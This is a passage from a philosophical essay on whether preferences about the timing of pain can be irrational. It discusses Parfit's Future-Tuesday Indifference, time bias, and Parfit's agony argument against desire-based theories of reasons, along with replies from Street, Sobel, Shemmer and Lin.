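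### Pain that feels the same

It is doubtful that Indy has the trait Parfit described. Chappell imagines locking him in a dungeon with no way to tell the time. One day Indy notices that he has stopped caring about his pain, and concludes that it must be Tuesday. His indifference therefore comes before any belief about the date. His pain on Tuesdays also feels different, because it comes without the distress. He may just avoid suffering, like the rest of us, and suffer less on Tuesdays.

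Chappell thinks that to test the trait itself, we must hold everything else equal and imagine a man whose psychology is the same all week and whose preferences are about Tuesdays as such. If he mistakes a Tuesday for a Wednesday, a pain will be as agonising for him as on any other day. Suppose he must choose between two sessions in a machine that can give a person any experience. In one, the machine gives him the whole experience of intense suffering on Tuesday, if necessary by making him believe it is Wednesday so that he can't distance himself from it. In the other, it gives him moderate suffering on Wednesday.

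Chappell asks whether Street's Indy would choose intense suffering on Tuesday over moderate suffering on Wednesday. A man with real Future-Tuesday Indifference would, but then he no longer seems reasonable. If Indy chooses the moderate suffering, he is sane, but he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. So Street has not shown us someone who has the trait and whom we find reasonable.

She could say that Indy would choose Wednesday. That would concede that he is not the man in Parfit's example, but she could add that he is the closest to that man we can properly imagine. Perhaps readers half picture someone like Indy and half picture themselves on the operating table, and call the mixture irrational. This would weaken Parfit's example somewhat, but it would not be a defence of Future-Tuesday Indifference.

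Street's theory also seems to commit her to saying that a man who chooses the intense suffering makes no mistake, if the choice fits with everything else he values. She can say that we find him unreasonable because we can't help judging him by what matters to us. I might say the same about a man who collects used bus tickets, but it is harder to regard someone who chooses ten times the suffering for nothing as merely having other interests.

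A better reply may be to ask what it means for two pains to feel the same. The example of the monk suggests that a person can have a painful sensation without minding it. If the machine reproduces only the sensation, Indy may feel exactly what he would feel on Wednesday without being troubled by it, and choosing Tuesday is sensible. If the machine also reproduces the minding, he will desperately want the pain to stop on Tuesday, so his indifference no longer lasts all week. The machine has made him like the man who changes at midnight, who makes us uneasy for the reasons already discussed.

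If the man in the machine minds the pain only because he falsely believes it is Wednesday, then by Hume's test we may call his wish for it to stop unreasonable, but not his indifference to Tuesday pain. This is strange, because someone in agony who has the date wrong does not seem to be mistaken about whether he has a reason to want the agony to end.

Chappell can avoid these complications by leaving out the brainwashing. He can stipulate that the man knows it is Tuesday, suffers as he would on any other day, and wants the pain to stop, yet thinks throughout that his suffering gives him no reason to have chosen differently. The man could stand by his settled preference while craving relief, much as a hunger striker stands by his decision not to eat while craving food. An instrumentalist might hope to find a conflict between the man's craving and his preference, but we don't think the hunger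 striker is incoherent, although he, unlike the man, is suffering for something.

If the man's attitudes did conflict, Street might have a new problem. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes someone who judges both that she ought to have the soup rather than the salad and that she ought to have the salad rather than the soup, fully aware that she can't have both. Street holds that people who contradict themselves this directly have not made genuine judgments. Since on her theory reasons come from judgments, this customer seems to have no reason to choose either dish, although both are nice, filling and cheap. A man in agony on a Tuesday might judge, equally firmly, that he has conclusive reason to end the pain and that he has no reason to end it. By parallel reasoning, neither judgment counts and he has no reason to end it, which is much harder to accept than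 the conclusion about lunch.

### The anorexic and Caligula

The subtitle of Street's paper refers to "ideally coherent eccentrics", of whom Indy is the mildest. The American philosopher Allan Gibbard invented two others who make the same point with more at stake. One is an anorexic who would rather starve to death than have a body plump enough to keep her alive. The other is a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants to make other people suffer. Both know all the relevant facts, and each one's desire fits with everything else they want.

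Gibbard's example differs from real anorexia, which often wrecks friendships, studies and other things the person cares about. An instrumentalist can criticise real anorexia on those grounds without judging the wish to be thin. But nothing matters more to Gibbard's anorexic than being thin. She also isn't mistaken about her weight, and she has vividly imagined what starving will be like. She passes the tests that Brandt and Smith proposed, unless all rational people would converge on the same desires. Smith now admits he did not show that they would.

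Caligula's preferences are as easy to write down as those of the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. If Caligula ranks outcomes by how much other people suffer in them, and prefers more suffering to less, his ranking is complete and transitive. He also treats like cases alike, since he doesn't care whether his victims live within a mile of the palace or what day it is.

For this reason, Parfit's complaint about arbitrary lines does not apply to him. Nor does it obviously apply to the anorexic, since being thin is not a matter of position. A value-based theorist has to say directly that nobody's suffering is worth wanting in this way, and that being thin is not worth dying for. She may not mind, because she arguably wanted to say the same sort of thing about Tuesdays. But anyone who hoped to show that these people are irrational on the neutral ground that their concerns are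 arbitrary will need another argument.

Street's defense of Indy doesn't help with Caligula or the anorexic either. Indy seemed reasonable once we filled in the details because his pain turned out not to trouble him. When we fill in the details about Caligula, we learn more about what he does to his victims, who suffer just as much however coherent he is. The anorexic's case may depend on the details. Some people will come to see her as they see a monk who fasts to death for an ideal, and others will think of her parents at the bedside and find the idea of respecting her choice monstrous.

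*Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes a familiar complaint that constructivism gives people both too many reasons and too few. On this theory, if the coherent Caligula judges that he has a reason to torture people for fun, he seems to have one. Someone who could save a drowning child without sacrificing anything, but judges that he has no reason to, seems to have none. A desire-based theory has similar consequences, except that reasons depend on what people want instead of what they judge.

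### Strange, cruel, imprudent

An instrumentalist can call all three of these people strange, and Caligula cruel, without calling any of them irrational. Many people will feel that this criticism is enough. If Caligula were tearing people apart, I would not think to complain that he was irrational.

But keeping the two charges apart has a drawback. Angra Mainyu, a commenter on exapologist's post, reports that Street deals with Caligula by separating moral reasons from what a person has most reason to do overall. The commenter adds that moral truths seem not to depend on anyone's attitudes, since it is hard to believe that Caligula would be a good man if people's attitudes were different. On Street's theory, though, truths about reasons do depend on attitudes. If both claims are right, Caligula can be evil without that giving him any reason to stop. Philosophers who agree with Foot about villains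 will find this tolerable. Others think that a moral criticism is hardly a criticism of someone if it has no bearing on what he has reason to do.

Whether "imprudent" applies is harder to decide, because it depends on what makes a person's life go well. Parfit distinguishes three kinds of theory about this. On a hedonistic theory, the best life for someone is the one with the most happiness. On a desire-fulfilment theory, it is the one that best fulfils her desires. On an objective list theory, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want to have or avoid them.

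These theories agree that agony is bad for most of us, but they disagree about the man who is indifferent all week. If pain he doesn't want to avoid can still be bad for him, he makes his life worse by taking 10 units on Tuesday instead of 1 on Wednesday, and an instrumentalist can call him imprudent. If his welfare consists in getting what he wants, he has lost nothing and is as prudent as anyone. Fehige explains welfare by desire, so he couldn't call the man imprudent unless he could show that the man would care about pain on Tuesdays if he fully imagined it. The man whose indifference ends when Tuesday begins is easier to criticise, because every Tuesday he very much wants not to be in pain.

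The anorexic's case is somewhere in between. On a desire-fulfilment theory that counts the desires of her whole life, starving might be a mistake if she would later have wanted other things and got them, but not if she would have gone on wanting only to be thin.

An instrumentalist can avoid this by combining a hedonistic theory of welfare with a desire-based theory of reasons. She would then say that the operation on Tuesday is bad for the man, but that this gives him no reason to avoid it, since he doesn't care. The combination is consistent, but it makes "imprudent" a rather odd word, because people who use it usually mean to give advice.

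Some of this disagreement is only verbal. If a follower of Hume avoids the word "irrational" but agrees that some desires give people no good reason to act, Parfit regards the difference between them as trivial. The substantive question is whether the man has a reason to avoid agony on Tuesday even if avoiding it serves nothing he cares about. Someone who denies that he has such a reason disagrees with Parfit, even if she calls the man mad.

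### What the intuition is worth

Most people who hear about Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays feel that he is irrational. How much this proves depends partly on what they are reacting to. They may be imagining their own distress in the operating theatre, suspecting that he has an undisclosed delusion about Tuesdays, or sensing that he will lose money. One reader of Chappell's post had pictured a man with the detachment of a Buddhist, and thought that this cast serious doubt on what Parfit said. After reading Chappell's version, he agreed that the man in it was irrational, but noticed that he was still filling in details that the story left open.

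The intuition survives when Chappell removes these distractions, which counts in Parfit's favour, but it could still be misleading. Indifference to injury has usually been fatal, so creatures like us would probably be alarmed by anyone who didn't mind being injured, whether or not he was making a mistake. If Indy's species had evolved to share his indifference, its philosophers might think it obvious that pain on future Tuesdays doesn't matter, and might use a human who cared about it as an example of irrational concern.

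But an instrumentalist can't dismiss intuitions altogether, since she relies on them herself. She thinks that the hotel guest who sits singing on the windowsill is irrational because it seems obvious that he is. Street says that her theory rests only on an analysis of what it is to value something, but Berker denies this. Suppose Ann judges that Bob has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, and that he can get there only by plane. Then by Ann's lights Bob has a reason to take a plane, but it doesn't follow that he really has one. So Street can't infer what Indy really has reason to do from what he has reason to do by his own lights, unless she also claims that a person's own lights settle what her reasons are.

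Street answers that we are asking only about this person's reasons, and that we should identify a person with the values she holds most strongly and centrally. Berker thinks that this too is a claim about what matters, and that only an intuition could support it. If he is right, we have to weigh the intuition that reasons depend on the person's own values against the intuition that agony on a Tuesday is worth avoiding. I don't see why the more abstract intuition should automatically outweigh the other, and many people find the one about agony stronger.

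This is a real problem for an instrumentalist, though perhaps one she can accept. Nobody has Future-Tuesday Indifference, and people may tolerate a strange answer about an imaginary person from a theory that is right about everyone who exists. Parfit foresaw the objection that the man's preference was too bizarre to be worth discussing, so he compared it with an extremely common one, the preference for a worse pain in a few weeks over a lesser pain this afternoon.

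## Caring more about the near and the future than about the far and the past

Many people would rather go to the dentist next month than this afternoon, even if waiting will make the visit more painful. Philosophers call this near bias, a preference for pleasures to come sooner and pains to come later. Most people are also glad when a pain is over and a little sad when a holiday ends. This is future bias, a preference for pains to be in the past and pleasures in the future. Both are forms of time bias, caring more or less about an experience only because of when it happens. If the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays is irrational because he draws an arbitrary line, most of us may be irrational for the same reason.

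A lot of ordinary impatience is not a preference for things only because they come sooner. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, lists three good reasons to prefer $100 now to $100 in a year. You can invest it, you may be richer next year and need it less, and you may be dead by then. None of these applies to a pleasure that you are certain to have and will enjoy just as much whenever it comes. A popular example of near bias is the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could eat one marshmallow immediately or wait fifteen minutes for two. But Phillips (2021), in *Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable*, notes that the children who didn't wait often came from poor homes and seem to have doubted that the second marshmallow would arrive. If they did doubt it, they had a good reason to eat the first one immediately.

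### The charge against near bias

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates suggests weighing near and distant pleasures against each other. He thinks near pleasures only look bigger, as near objects do. If people put off the dentist because they underestimate how much the later visit will hurt, Hume can say they have a false belief. The harder case is a woman who knows exactly how much more it will hurt and still prefers to wait.

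Podgorski's survey of the debate, *Rationality and Time Bias* (2025), sets out the argument that it is irrational to prefer a pain to come later rather than sooner. According to this argument, a rational person's preferences don't depend on arbitrary differences, and a difference between two things is arbitrary if it gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Whether a pain comes soon or late is supposed to be arbitrary in this sense.

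A follower of Hume, who recognises no reasons for final ends, will reject the first step. Someone with a less extreme view may accept such reasons but think it permissible to have preferences without them. On some desire-based theories, the woman's preference itself gives her a reason to have it. If it is good for her to get what she wants, and she wants her pain to come later, then later pain is in one way better for her.

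Podgorski points out that the same replies would defend an imaginary man, Garfield, who minds pain on Mondays more than pain on other days, whether the Monday is past or future. The argument from arbitrariness is therefore about as strong against the woman as against Garfield, unless she can show that nearness matters in a way that Mondays don't.

### Parfit's suggestion about later selves

Parfit concluded that it can be rational for a person to care less about her more distant future. On his view, she has special reason to care about her own future partly because of psychological connectedness, the number of direct links between her mind now and her mind then. These links include memories and lasting beliefs, intentions and character traits. She will remember today's lunch tomorrow, for example, but probably not in twenty years. There are usually fewer links over longer periods, which would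 justify her caring less in a way that distance in time alone would not.

Ahmed argues that this defence justifies only a self-defeating kind of near bias. Suppose that a woman cares about each future day in proportion to the links that will last until then. Half of her links are memories, and she loses 50 per cent of these each day. The other half are character traits, and she loses 20 per cent of these each day. (The rates are absurdly fast, but they keep the sums short.) The share of her links that survives after T days is

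C(T) = 0.5 × 0.5^T + 0.5 × 0.8^T

which gives 0.65 after one day, 0.445 after two and about 0.319 after three. From where she stands today, a unit of well-being in two days is worth 0.445 / 0.65, or about 0.68, of a unit tomorrow. But a unit in three days is worth about 0.72 of a unit in two days. Her memories fade first, so the slower-changing traits make up more and more of what remains, and she minds a day's delay less the further off it is.

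If she discounts in this way every day, her preferences can reverse as a date approaches. Ahmed illustrates the danger with more extreme figures. On Monday a woman expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. At this distance she counts a Thursday unit as 0.8 of a Wednesday unit, so she gives up 20 units on Wednesday for 30 more on Thursday. On Tuesday, with Wednesday only a day away, she counts a Thursday unit as just 0.2 of a Wednesday unit. She now gives up 40 units on Thursday for 10 more on Wednesday:

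At the start: 60 on Wednesday, 60 on Thursday

After Monday's trade: 40 and 90

After Tuesday's trade: 50 and 50

She has lost 10 units on each day and gained nothing. Foreseeing the second offer won't prevent this loss if the offer is coming whatever she does. If she refuses on Monday, she will still accept on Tuesday and end up with 70 and 20, which she values on Monday at 70 + 0.8 × 20 = 86. She values the result of both trades at 50 + 0.8 × 50 = 90, so she knowingly makes both.

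She could avoid these reversals by discounting exponentially, that is, by the same proportion for every day of delay. Callender (2022) writes in *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?* that this is the form of near bias that economists accept as rational, while philosophers commonly dismiss near bias altogether. But studies suggest that real people, like the woman in Ahmed's example, mind a delay less when it is further off.

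Podgorski doubts that Ahmed has shown the person who discounts her future to be irrational. She loses only because she discounts it in the same way on Monday and Tuesday. If she had become more patient by Tuesday, she would have refused the second trade. Ahmed asks why having lived longer should affect how much she ought to care about her future. Podgorski answers that a change in her patience, like other changes of preference, may be permissible even if nothing requires it.

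Podgorski objects more directly to Parfit's suggestion, using the example of Jekyll, who needs a painful operation and a pill, both in a week's time. For a day, the pill will take away his memories and change his personality. The operation will last one hour if he has it before taking the pill and two hours if he has it while the pill is working. The man who would suffer the two hours has few links with Jekyll as he is now, so if connectedness matters as much as Parfit's suggestion requires, Jekyll should seriously consider the longer operation, which seems wrong.

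Parfit could soften the result, because he also gave weight to continuity, the overlapping chain of day-to-day links that normally lasts a whole life. But any discount gives Jekyll some reason to accept a slightly longer operation under the pill, and it is hard to see why forgetting his past would make an hour of agony matter less. The links also don't weaken steadily with time. A student about to go through a phase of extreme socialism and then return to her present views may have more in common with herself in ten years than with herself next spring.

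### An operation yesterday or today

Parfit's best-known case of future bias takes place in a hospital where patients must stay awake during surgery and afterwards take a drug that makes them forget it. He imagines waking up there with no memory of going to sleep. The nurse knows he is one of two patients but can't remember which. Either he had an operation yesterday that hurt for ten hours, or he will have one later today that will hurt for one hour. While she goes to check, he hopes he had the operation yesterday, although this would mean nine more hours of pain in his life.

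Most philosophers share this preference, and experiments suggest that it is common. *Memory, Anticipation, and Future Bias* reports that people in one study preferred a bad event in the past to one only a tenth as bad in the future. *How Much Do We Discount Past Pleasures?*, by Greene, Latham and colleagues, reports that people preferred a future pleasure to a past one twice as great, but not to a past one ten times as great. Callender mentions another study that found Parfit's preference to be weaker than philosophers often think.

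It is hard to say why a pain should matter less once it is over. One answer is that we can't change the past. But Phillips observes that if you were certain to be tortured this afternoon, you couldn't change that either, and you would still rather it had happened yesterday. Another answer is that the past no longer exists, but most views of time that say this also say that the future doesn't exist yet. Podgorski notes that almost nobody holds the view that would best support this answer, on which the future is real and the past is not.

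Parfit's defence of near bias doesn't justify caring more about the future than the past, because a person has about as much in common with herself yesterday as with herself tomorrow. It may just be a basic fact that the future matters more, but someone who says this can hardly demand a deeper explanation from Garfield.

Greene and Sullivan (2015) conclude in *Against Time Bias* that philosophers can't consistently reject near bias while accepting future bias, as most do. They think anyone who rejects near bias should be neutral about time altogether.

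### Putting off a good dinner

Greene and Sullivan argue that future bias affects choices when a person also wants to avoid regret, even though nobody can choose a past pain over a future one. In their example, Jack wins a free meal on Monday morning at a fancy French restaurant and has to choose an evening that week to eat there.

Suppose that dinner would give him 10 units of pleasure on Monday but only 8 on Sunday, the last possible evening, when the best cook is away. Suppose also that future pleasures count in full with him and past ones count for nothing. The two dinners are then worth the following to him at different times:

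| When Jack considers the choice | Dinner on Monday | Dinner on Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| Monday morning | 10 | 8 |
| Tuesday morning to Sunday afternoon | 0 | 8 |
| After Sunday | 0 | 0 |

If Jack eats on Monday, he will spend the rest of the week wishing he had waited, but if he waits, he will have no regrets once the week is over. Greene and Sullivan hold that people may avoid an option they know they will regret in favour of one they know they will never regret. They infer that Jack may wait until Sunday and accept the worse dinner, which they find absurd and blame on his future bias.

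Podgorski replies that Jack will regret booking Sunday as soon as he does it, because on Monday morning both dinners are still ahead of him and he has chosen the worse one. He would regret either choice, so the principle doesn't favour waiting. If both dinners were worth 10, waiting would spare him any regret, but he would also lose nothing by it, and saving a treat for the weekend isn't very absurd.

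The numbers also depend on his not caring at all about past pleasures. If past pleasures counted for a fifth of their original value, then after Sunday the Monday dinner would be worth 2 to him and the Sunday dinner 1.6, and he would spend the rest of his life regretting that he had waited.

The principle about regret is doubtful anyway. Podgorski borrows a case from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in which you choose between two menus. With the first, you take a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet, and love chocolate ice cream even more, and then you get the sorbet. With the second, you take a pill that makes you hate both desserts, the sorbet slightly more, and then you get the ice cream. You will regret only the first menu, because you will wish you had the ice cream instead. But it would be strange to choose a dessert you will hate over one you will love.

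Even if the principle were true, the argument would show only that it is irrational to combine future bias with an aversion to regret. *Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?* (Braddon-Mitchell, Latham and Miller, 2023) compares this with circular preferences, where only the combination is irrational. A moderate Humean can tell Jack to give up one of the two attitudes without having to say which.

### A quarter of the students

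Braddon-Mitchell, Latham and Miller also tested whether people are both future-biased and strongly averse to risk, meaning that they will give something up to make the worst outcome less bad. The philosopher Tom Dougherty had argued in 2011 that someone with both traits will choose extra pain and get nothing in return.

In their version, a patient is equally likely to be on either of two courses of surgery. The early course is four hours on Monday and one on Thursday, and the late course is three hours on Thursday. On Sunday she can take a yellow pill, which shortens Thursday's operation by 29 minutes if she is on the early course and lengthens it by 31 minutes if she is on the late one. On Wednesday, when she can't remember whether she had surgery on Monday, she can take a blue pill, which adds 30 minutes on the early course and removes 30 on the late one. Each pill shortens surgery on the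 course that looks worse when she takes it, but taking both gives her one extra minute of pain on either course.

The researchers put the case to 100 philosophy undergraduates and kept the answers of the 75 who passed all the comprehension checks. Of these, 37 took the yellow pill and 34 took the blue one, including 19 who took both, so about a quarter accepted the extra minute. The researchers had predicted that most people would take both pills. Those who took one pill were no more or less likely to take the other.

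But refusing the blue pill doesn't show that a student lacked future bias. The pill doesn't change the expected amount of future pain, so a future-biased person who is indifferent to risk has no reason to take it. Many of the 41 students who refused it might still have shared Parfit's hope in the hospital.

Dougherty (2015), in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, offers a case that involves neither risk nor regret. Victoria eats at a restaurant that asks guests to pay whatever the meal is worth to them. She looks forward to 50 minutes of pleasure, which she values at a dollar a minute, so she plans to leave $50. But five minutes of past pleasure matter to her only as much as one minute of future pleasure. After eating, she decides that the meal is worth $10 and leaves that amount.

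Dougherty thinks Victoria should have a settled view of what the meal is worth, because her earlier and later selves are equally her and have to share the same money. He thinks this change of preference is irrational, though not all such changes are. A defender of future bias could agree that the price should stay fixed and still say Victoria may prefer her pleasures to be ahead of her. Dougherty answers that this would violate transitivity, because if a past minute and a future minute are each worth exactly a dollar to her, she can't prefer one to the other.

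That seems right, but she can let the price change instead. Before the meal she values the coming pleasure at $50, and afterwards she values the past pleasure at $10. Her preferences are transitive at both times. Dougherty has shown that future bias commits her to changing her price, but someone who doubts that people must be neutral about time may not see why she shouldn't change it.

### Whether anyone can assess a preference about the past

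Phillips thinks both sides are wrong, because future bias is neither rational nor irrational. Suppose a magician offers you either a superb holiday in your past or a pleasant one in your future. Phillips holds that we can assess your preference only if you could, in principle, imagine both options well enough to see how much each matters to you. To appreciate how enjoyable a holiday is, you have to imagine it from the inside, as happening now. But you also have to represent the first holiday as past, and you can't coherently represent the same experience as both past and present.

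Other ways of imagining the options seem to change them. If you picture yourself with happy memories, you leave out the holiday itself, which you might have had and forgotten. If you compare two whole lives from the outside, one with an earlier holiday and one with a later one, you leave out which holiday is already over. Phillips concludes that nobody can represent the options properly, and that nobody's future bias can therefore be assessed.

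It isn't clear why you need to do all this in a single act of imagination. You could imagine the holiday from the inside and then remind yourself that it is over. People planning next year's holiday also imagine it as if it were happening, and we don't conclude that their preferences can't be assessed. Phillips accepts that the difficulty also arises for the future holiday, and probably for near bias as philosophers usually define it.

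Phillips therefore suggests defining near bias by what people do. We could then call it irrational when it makes them act against their own interests, and would no longer have to explain why future bias is rational when near bias is not. But Victoria acts on her future bias when she leaves $10 instead of $50, so it isn't obvious that only near bias can be defined this way. Phillips also concedes that rejecting one of the argument's premises may be the best response.

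### Which differences in time matter

In a survey of the debate, Podgorski is pessimistic about nearly all the arguments on both sides. Those that appeal to exploitation or regret depend on disputed claims about how a person's preferences at different times must fit together. The attempts to justify near bias and future bias don't explain why some times should matter more than others. Podgorski thinks that the debate therefore depends heavily on the argument from arbitrariness, and that this argument's success depends on whether some reasons for preferences are independent of what people want.

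This is awkward for anyone who wants to condemn indifference to future Tuesdays as arbitrary. If they say that a pain's timing never gives a reason to care more or less about it, they also condemn people who knowingly put off the dentist and everyone who would share Parfit's hope in the hospital. Some philosophers accept this consequence. Dougherty reports that David Brink, who defends neutrality about time, finds future bias less compelling once he sets aside the unpleasantness of dreading a pain. But the case against the Tuesday man relied heavily on how obvious his mistake seemed. To many people it seems just as obvious that the patient should hope his operation is over, and it would be odd to trust one reaction and dismiss the other without saying why.

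She could say instead that only some differences in time matter. "It's over" sounds like a better reason for not minding a pain than "it's on a Tuesday". But she then has to explain which differences matter, or she may only be listing the preferences that seem normal to her. A value-based theorist might reply that explanations have to stop somewhere, but then the charge of arbitrariness again depends on her view of which reasons there are.

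An instrumentalist doesn't face this choice, because she doesn't condemn any of these preferences for favouring the wrong time. She can still criticise a man who each month puts off going to the dentist and wishes he had gone, if he wants to stop putting it off.

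## Parfit's argument from future agony and the desire-based reply

Parfit's later book *On What Matters* (2011) contains an argument against desire-based theories that doesn't depend on strange calendars or arbitrary lines. Parfit calls it decisive. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, sets it out roughly as follows:

1. Everyone has a reason now to want to avoid future agony, and to try to avoid it if they can.
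2. There could be a person who knows that something will cause him agony later but who, even after informed deliberation, has no present desire that avoiding it would serve.
3. On a desire-based theory, this person has no reason now to want to avoid the agony.
4. So desire-based theories are false.

Sobel defends desire-based theories, but he accepts that everyone has a reason to avoid future agony. He thinks this makes Parfit's argument harder to resist than the old complaint that such theories give people no reason to be moral unless they care about morality. Many desire-based theorists readily accept that a villain may have no reason to reform, but denying that someone has a reason to avoid his own agony is much less comfortable.

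Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, describes someone much like the person Parfit imagines. A young mountaineer jumps from rock to rock at the edge of a cliff, without a rope. If he falls, he will be in terrible pain and may curse his younger self for the rest of his life. He knows this and says he couldn't care less. Fehige would suspect that he has not properly imagined the fall, and that is probably true of most young men who say this. But Parfit needs only one possible person who would stay indifferent even when vividly informed, and Sobel grants that there could be one.

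### Disliking a pain and wanting it to stop

Parfit responds to the objection that nobody can be in agony without wanting it to end. He grants that the mountaineer will badly want the pain to stop once it starts, but he distinguishes disliking a sensation from wanting not to be in the state of having a sensation one dislikes. By agony he means having a sensation that one intensely dislikes while feeling it. The dislike makes the state bad, and without it the same sensation would be harmless.

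On Parfit's view, people have no reason for such a dislike, just as they have no reason to love cold showers. *hedonism vs qualia preferentism* (2009), a blog post that discusses this view, uses the example of wine. If a woman would enjoy fine wine more than cheap wine, she has a reason to want to like fine wine, but she has no reason to like it, just as she has no reason to bleed.

According to Parfit, dislikes differ from desires in several ways. A woman can fulfil her desire to be free of a toothache by losing either the sensation or her dislike of it, but it makes no sense to talk of fulfilling the dislike. She can want to avoid next week's toothache, but she can't dislike it yet. She can have reasons to want to be free of pain, but not to dislike a sensation. Dislikes, unlike desires, can also give people reasons.

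Sobel objects that this last difference assumes what Parfit is trying to prove. The other differences show that disliking a sensation is not the same as wanting to be rid of a disliked state, but both could still be kinds of desire. Sobel also can't see how someone could dislike a toothache more than a headache without preferring the headache, at least based on how each feels. The philosopher Roger Crisp suggested that someone who had never felt serious pain might briefly want it for its novelty without enjoying it. Sobel replies that this person wants something new and doesn't want the pain for how it feels.

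Parfit did not always distinguish dislikes from desires. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, he wrote that what pains and pleasures have in common is their relation to our desires. In *Rationality and Reasons*, he called likes and dislikes "hedonic desires".

The name may not matter much, since Sobel thinks the dispute was always about whether our reasons ultimately come from our being for some things and against others. Anyone who says that a dislike we have no reason for can give us a reason has accepted part of the desire-based view. The American philosopher Chris Heathwood replied that the reason comes from the whole state of having a sensation while wanting or not wanting it, and the desire is only part of that state. But Heathwood allows that the sensation could be anything, and Sobel infers that the reason comes entirely from the desire.

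### Where a reason to want something comes from

On Parfit's theory, the facts that give someone a reason to do something also give him a reason to want what he would achieve by doing it. The fact that a fall would be agonising gives a mountaineer a reason both to want to avoid falling and to use a rope. Having that desire would not add to these reasons.

A desire-based theorist has to find the reason in some desire. The mountaineer may want to go on climbing next year, which gives him a reason to want to stay uninjured. But a reason to want to avoid agony for its own sake would have to come from already wanting to avoid it, and Parfit thinks that wanting something can't be a reason to want it. So on a desire-based theory, every chain of reasons ends in a desire that the person has no reason to have. Parfit denies that such a desire can give anyone a reason, and says these theories are "built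 on sand".

Parfit thinks Hume once forgot his own theory. Hume describes a man who exercises to stay healthy and wants health because sickness is painful. The man can give no further reason for hating pain, and Hume comments that something must be "desirable on its own account". Parfit says Hume should have written "desired". To call a thing desirable is to say that its features give us reasons to want it, and Hume denied that there were such reasons.

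But Parfit's own theory also rests on attitudes that people have no reason to have. On his view, disliking a sensation gives us reasons, although we have no reason to dislike it. So he can't hold in general that an attitude gives us a reason only if we have a reason for it, and he needs some other explanation of why these dislikes can give us reasons but desires that we have no reason to have can't.

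Shemmer (2013), in *Self-Governance, Reasons and Self-Determination*, examines an argument that might fill this gap, which Parfit shares with the philosopher Jonathan Dancy. Suppose that a man has no reason to keep a certain desire. He could then rationally will it away, if he were able to, and any reason it gave him to act would disappear too. But people are supposed to be unable to rationally will away a reason. Shemmer accepts this and concludes that a desire can give someone a reason to act only if it also gives him a reason to keep it. Parfit finds the result absurd, because a desire for future pain would then be a reason to go on wanting future pain. Shemmer answers that most people have a settled policy of ignoring passing wishes for things that will hurt them, so this desire gives them no reasons. He thinks that our intuitions come from such cases and are weak evidence about the rare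 person without that policy.

The step that Shemmer accepts is doubtful. A man who hates the taste of coriander has a reason to avoid it, but no particular reason to go on hating it. If a hypnotist cured him of the dislike, his reason to avoid coriander would disappear, and nobody would think him irrational for seeing the hypnotist. So people can rationally get rid of at least some reasons by giving up an attitude, and a follower of Hume need not say that a desire gives someone a reason to keep it.

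### Counting the desires to come

None of this yet settles the mountaineer's case, because he will not dislike his injuries until he has them. Sobel reports that in conversation Parfit put more weight on this gap in time than on the difference between dislikes and desires. In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit describes a smoker who doesn't care about her later life. If she gets lung cancer, it will frustrate many strong desires she has by then. But Parfit says that anyone who treats those future desires as reasons for her to stop smoking now has switched to a value-based theory.

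Sobel's main reply is that Parfit stipulates, without argument, that only present desires can give reasons on a desire-based theory. He suspects that Parfit is thinking of Williams, who held that a reason must be able to explain what a person does after sound deliberation. A desire that someone doesn't yet have can't explain what he does today. Sobel sees no need to accept that restriction. He proposes the Reasons Transfer Principle, which says that if a person will later have a reason to get something, he now has a reason to help himself get it later. When the mountaineer lies injured, his dislike of the pain will give him a reason to escape it. The principle therefore implies that he has a reason to use a rope today, whatever he wants now.

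Sobel builds the principle into his account of sound deliberation, along with the rule that people should take the means to their ends. He thinks a desire-based theorist can accept both, because they help people get what they care about without prescribing what to care about.

Nagel had asked why a person who has to take account of desires she doesn't have yet shouldn't also take account of other people's desires. Sobel answers that people last through time, so her later desires are as much hers as her present ones, and her neighbour's are not. Shemmer finds this inconclusive. A woman's birthday in ten years' time will be hers, but that doesn't mean she should celebrate it today. Likewise, the fact that a later desire will be hers doesn't show that she has to take account of it now.

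Past desires also cause trouble. A child may want to drive a fire engine when he is fifty, but if he has lost interest by then, his old wish seems to give him no reason to do it. Sobel can exclude the old wish by saying that only desires about the present moment are an original source of reasons, and that the principle then carries those reasons back to earlier times. Shemmer objects that most of our desires concern the future, such as a desire to dance tonight. Sobel can account for that desire, because the person will presumably still want to dance when tonight comes. It is harder to see how he could account for the desire of Fehige's dying writer, who wants people to read her book after she dies, when she will no longer have any desires.

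Shemmer also imagines that he will one day lose all his intellectual interests and care only about getting rich. He doesn't think such a life is wrong, but it doesn't appeal to him. The case raises the question of whether he must start saving now to serve aims he doesn't share. Sobel admits that conflicts between present and future values need more discussion, and mentions that a narrower principle, covering only agony, would be enough to answer Parfit. But someone who gives weight to future agony and not to a future desire for wealth needs a reason to treat agony as special. The natural reason is that agony is worth avoiding in a way that being poor is not, and accepting it would bring them close to a value-based theory.

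Lin (2017), in *Future Desires, the Agony Argument, and Subjectivism about Reasons*, raises a different problem, about which future desires count. Suppose that a woman can take a tablet today that will prevent agony tomorrow. If only the desires she will actually have count, taking the tablet won't serve a desire to escape the agony, because she will never have that desire if she takes it. She would therefore have a reason to take the tablet only if she didn't take it. Also counting the desires she would have if she acted differently would avoid this problem, but it would give a non-smoker a reason to stock up on cigarettes, because she would crave them if she took up smoking.

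A theorist could instead ask how well each possible future would satisfy the desires the person would have in it. Without the tablet, she will have a strong unsatisfied desire tomorrow, which counts against that future. But if satisfied desires count in favour of a future, she has a reason to take a drug that gives her a pointless craving every morning, provided she can always satisfy it. And if only unsatisfied desires count, the pleasure of a party gives her no reason to go unless she already wants to.

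In 2017, Lin concluded that even a theory that counts future desires has an implausible implication, either about agony or about something else. Lin (2021) is more hopeful in *Philosopher Spotlight*, where he says that such a theory has significant advantages over one that counts only present desires, and that he has proposed a way of deciding which future desires count.

### Whether Sobel's theory is still Hume's

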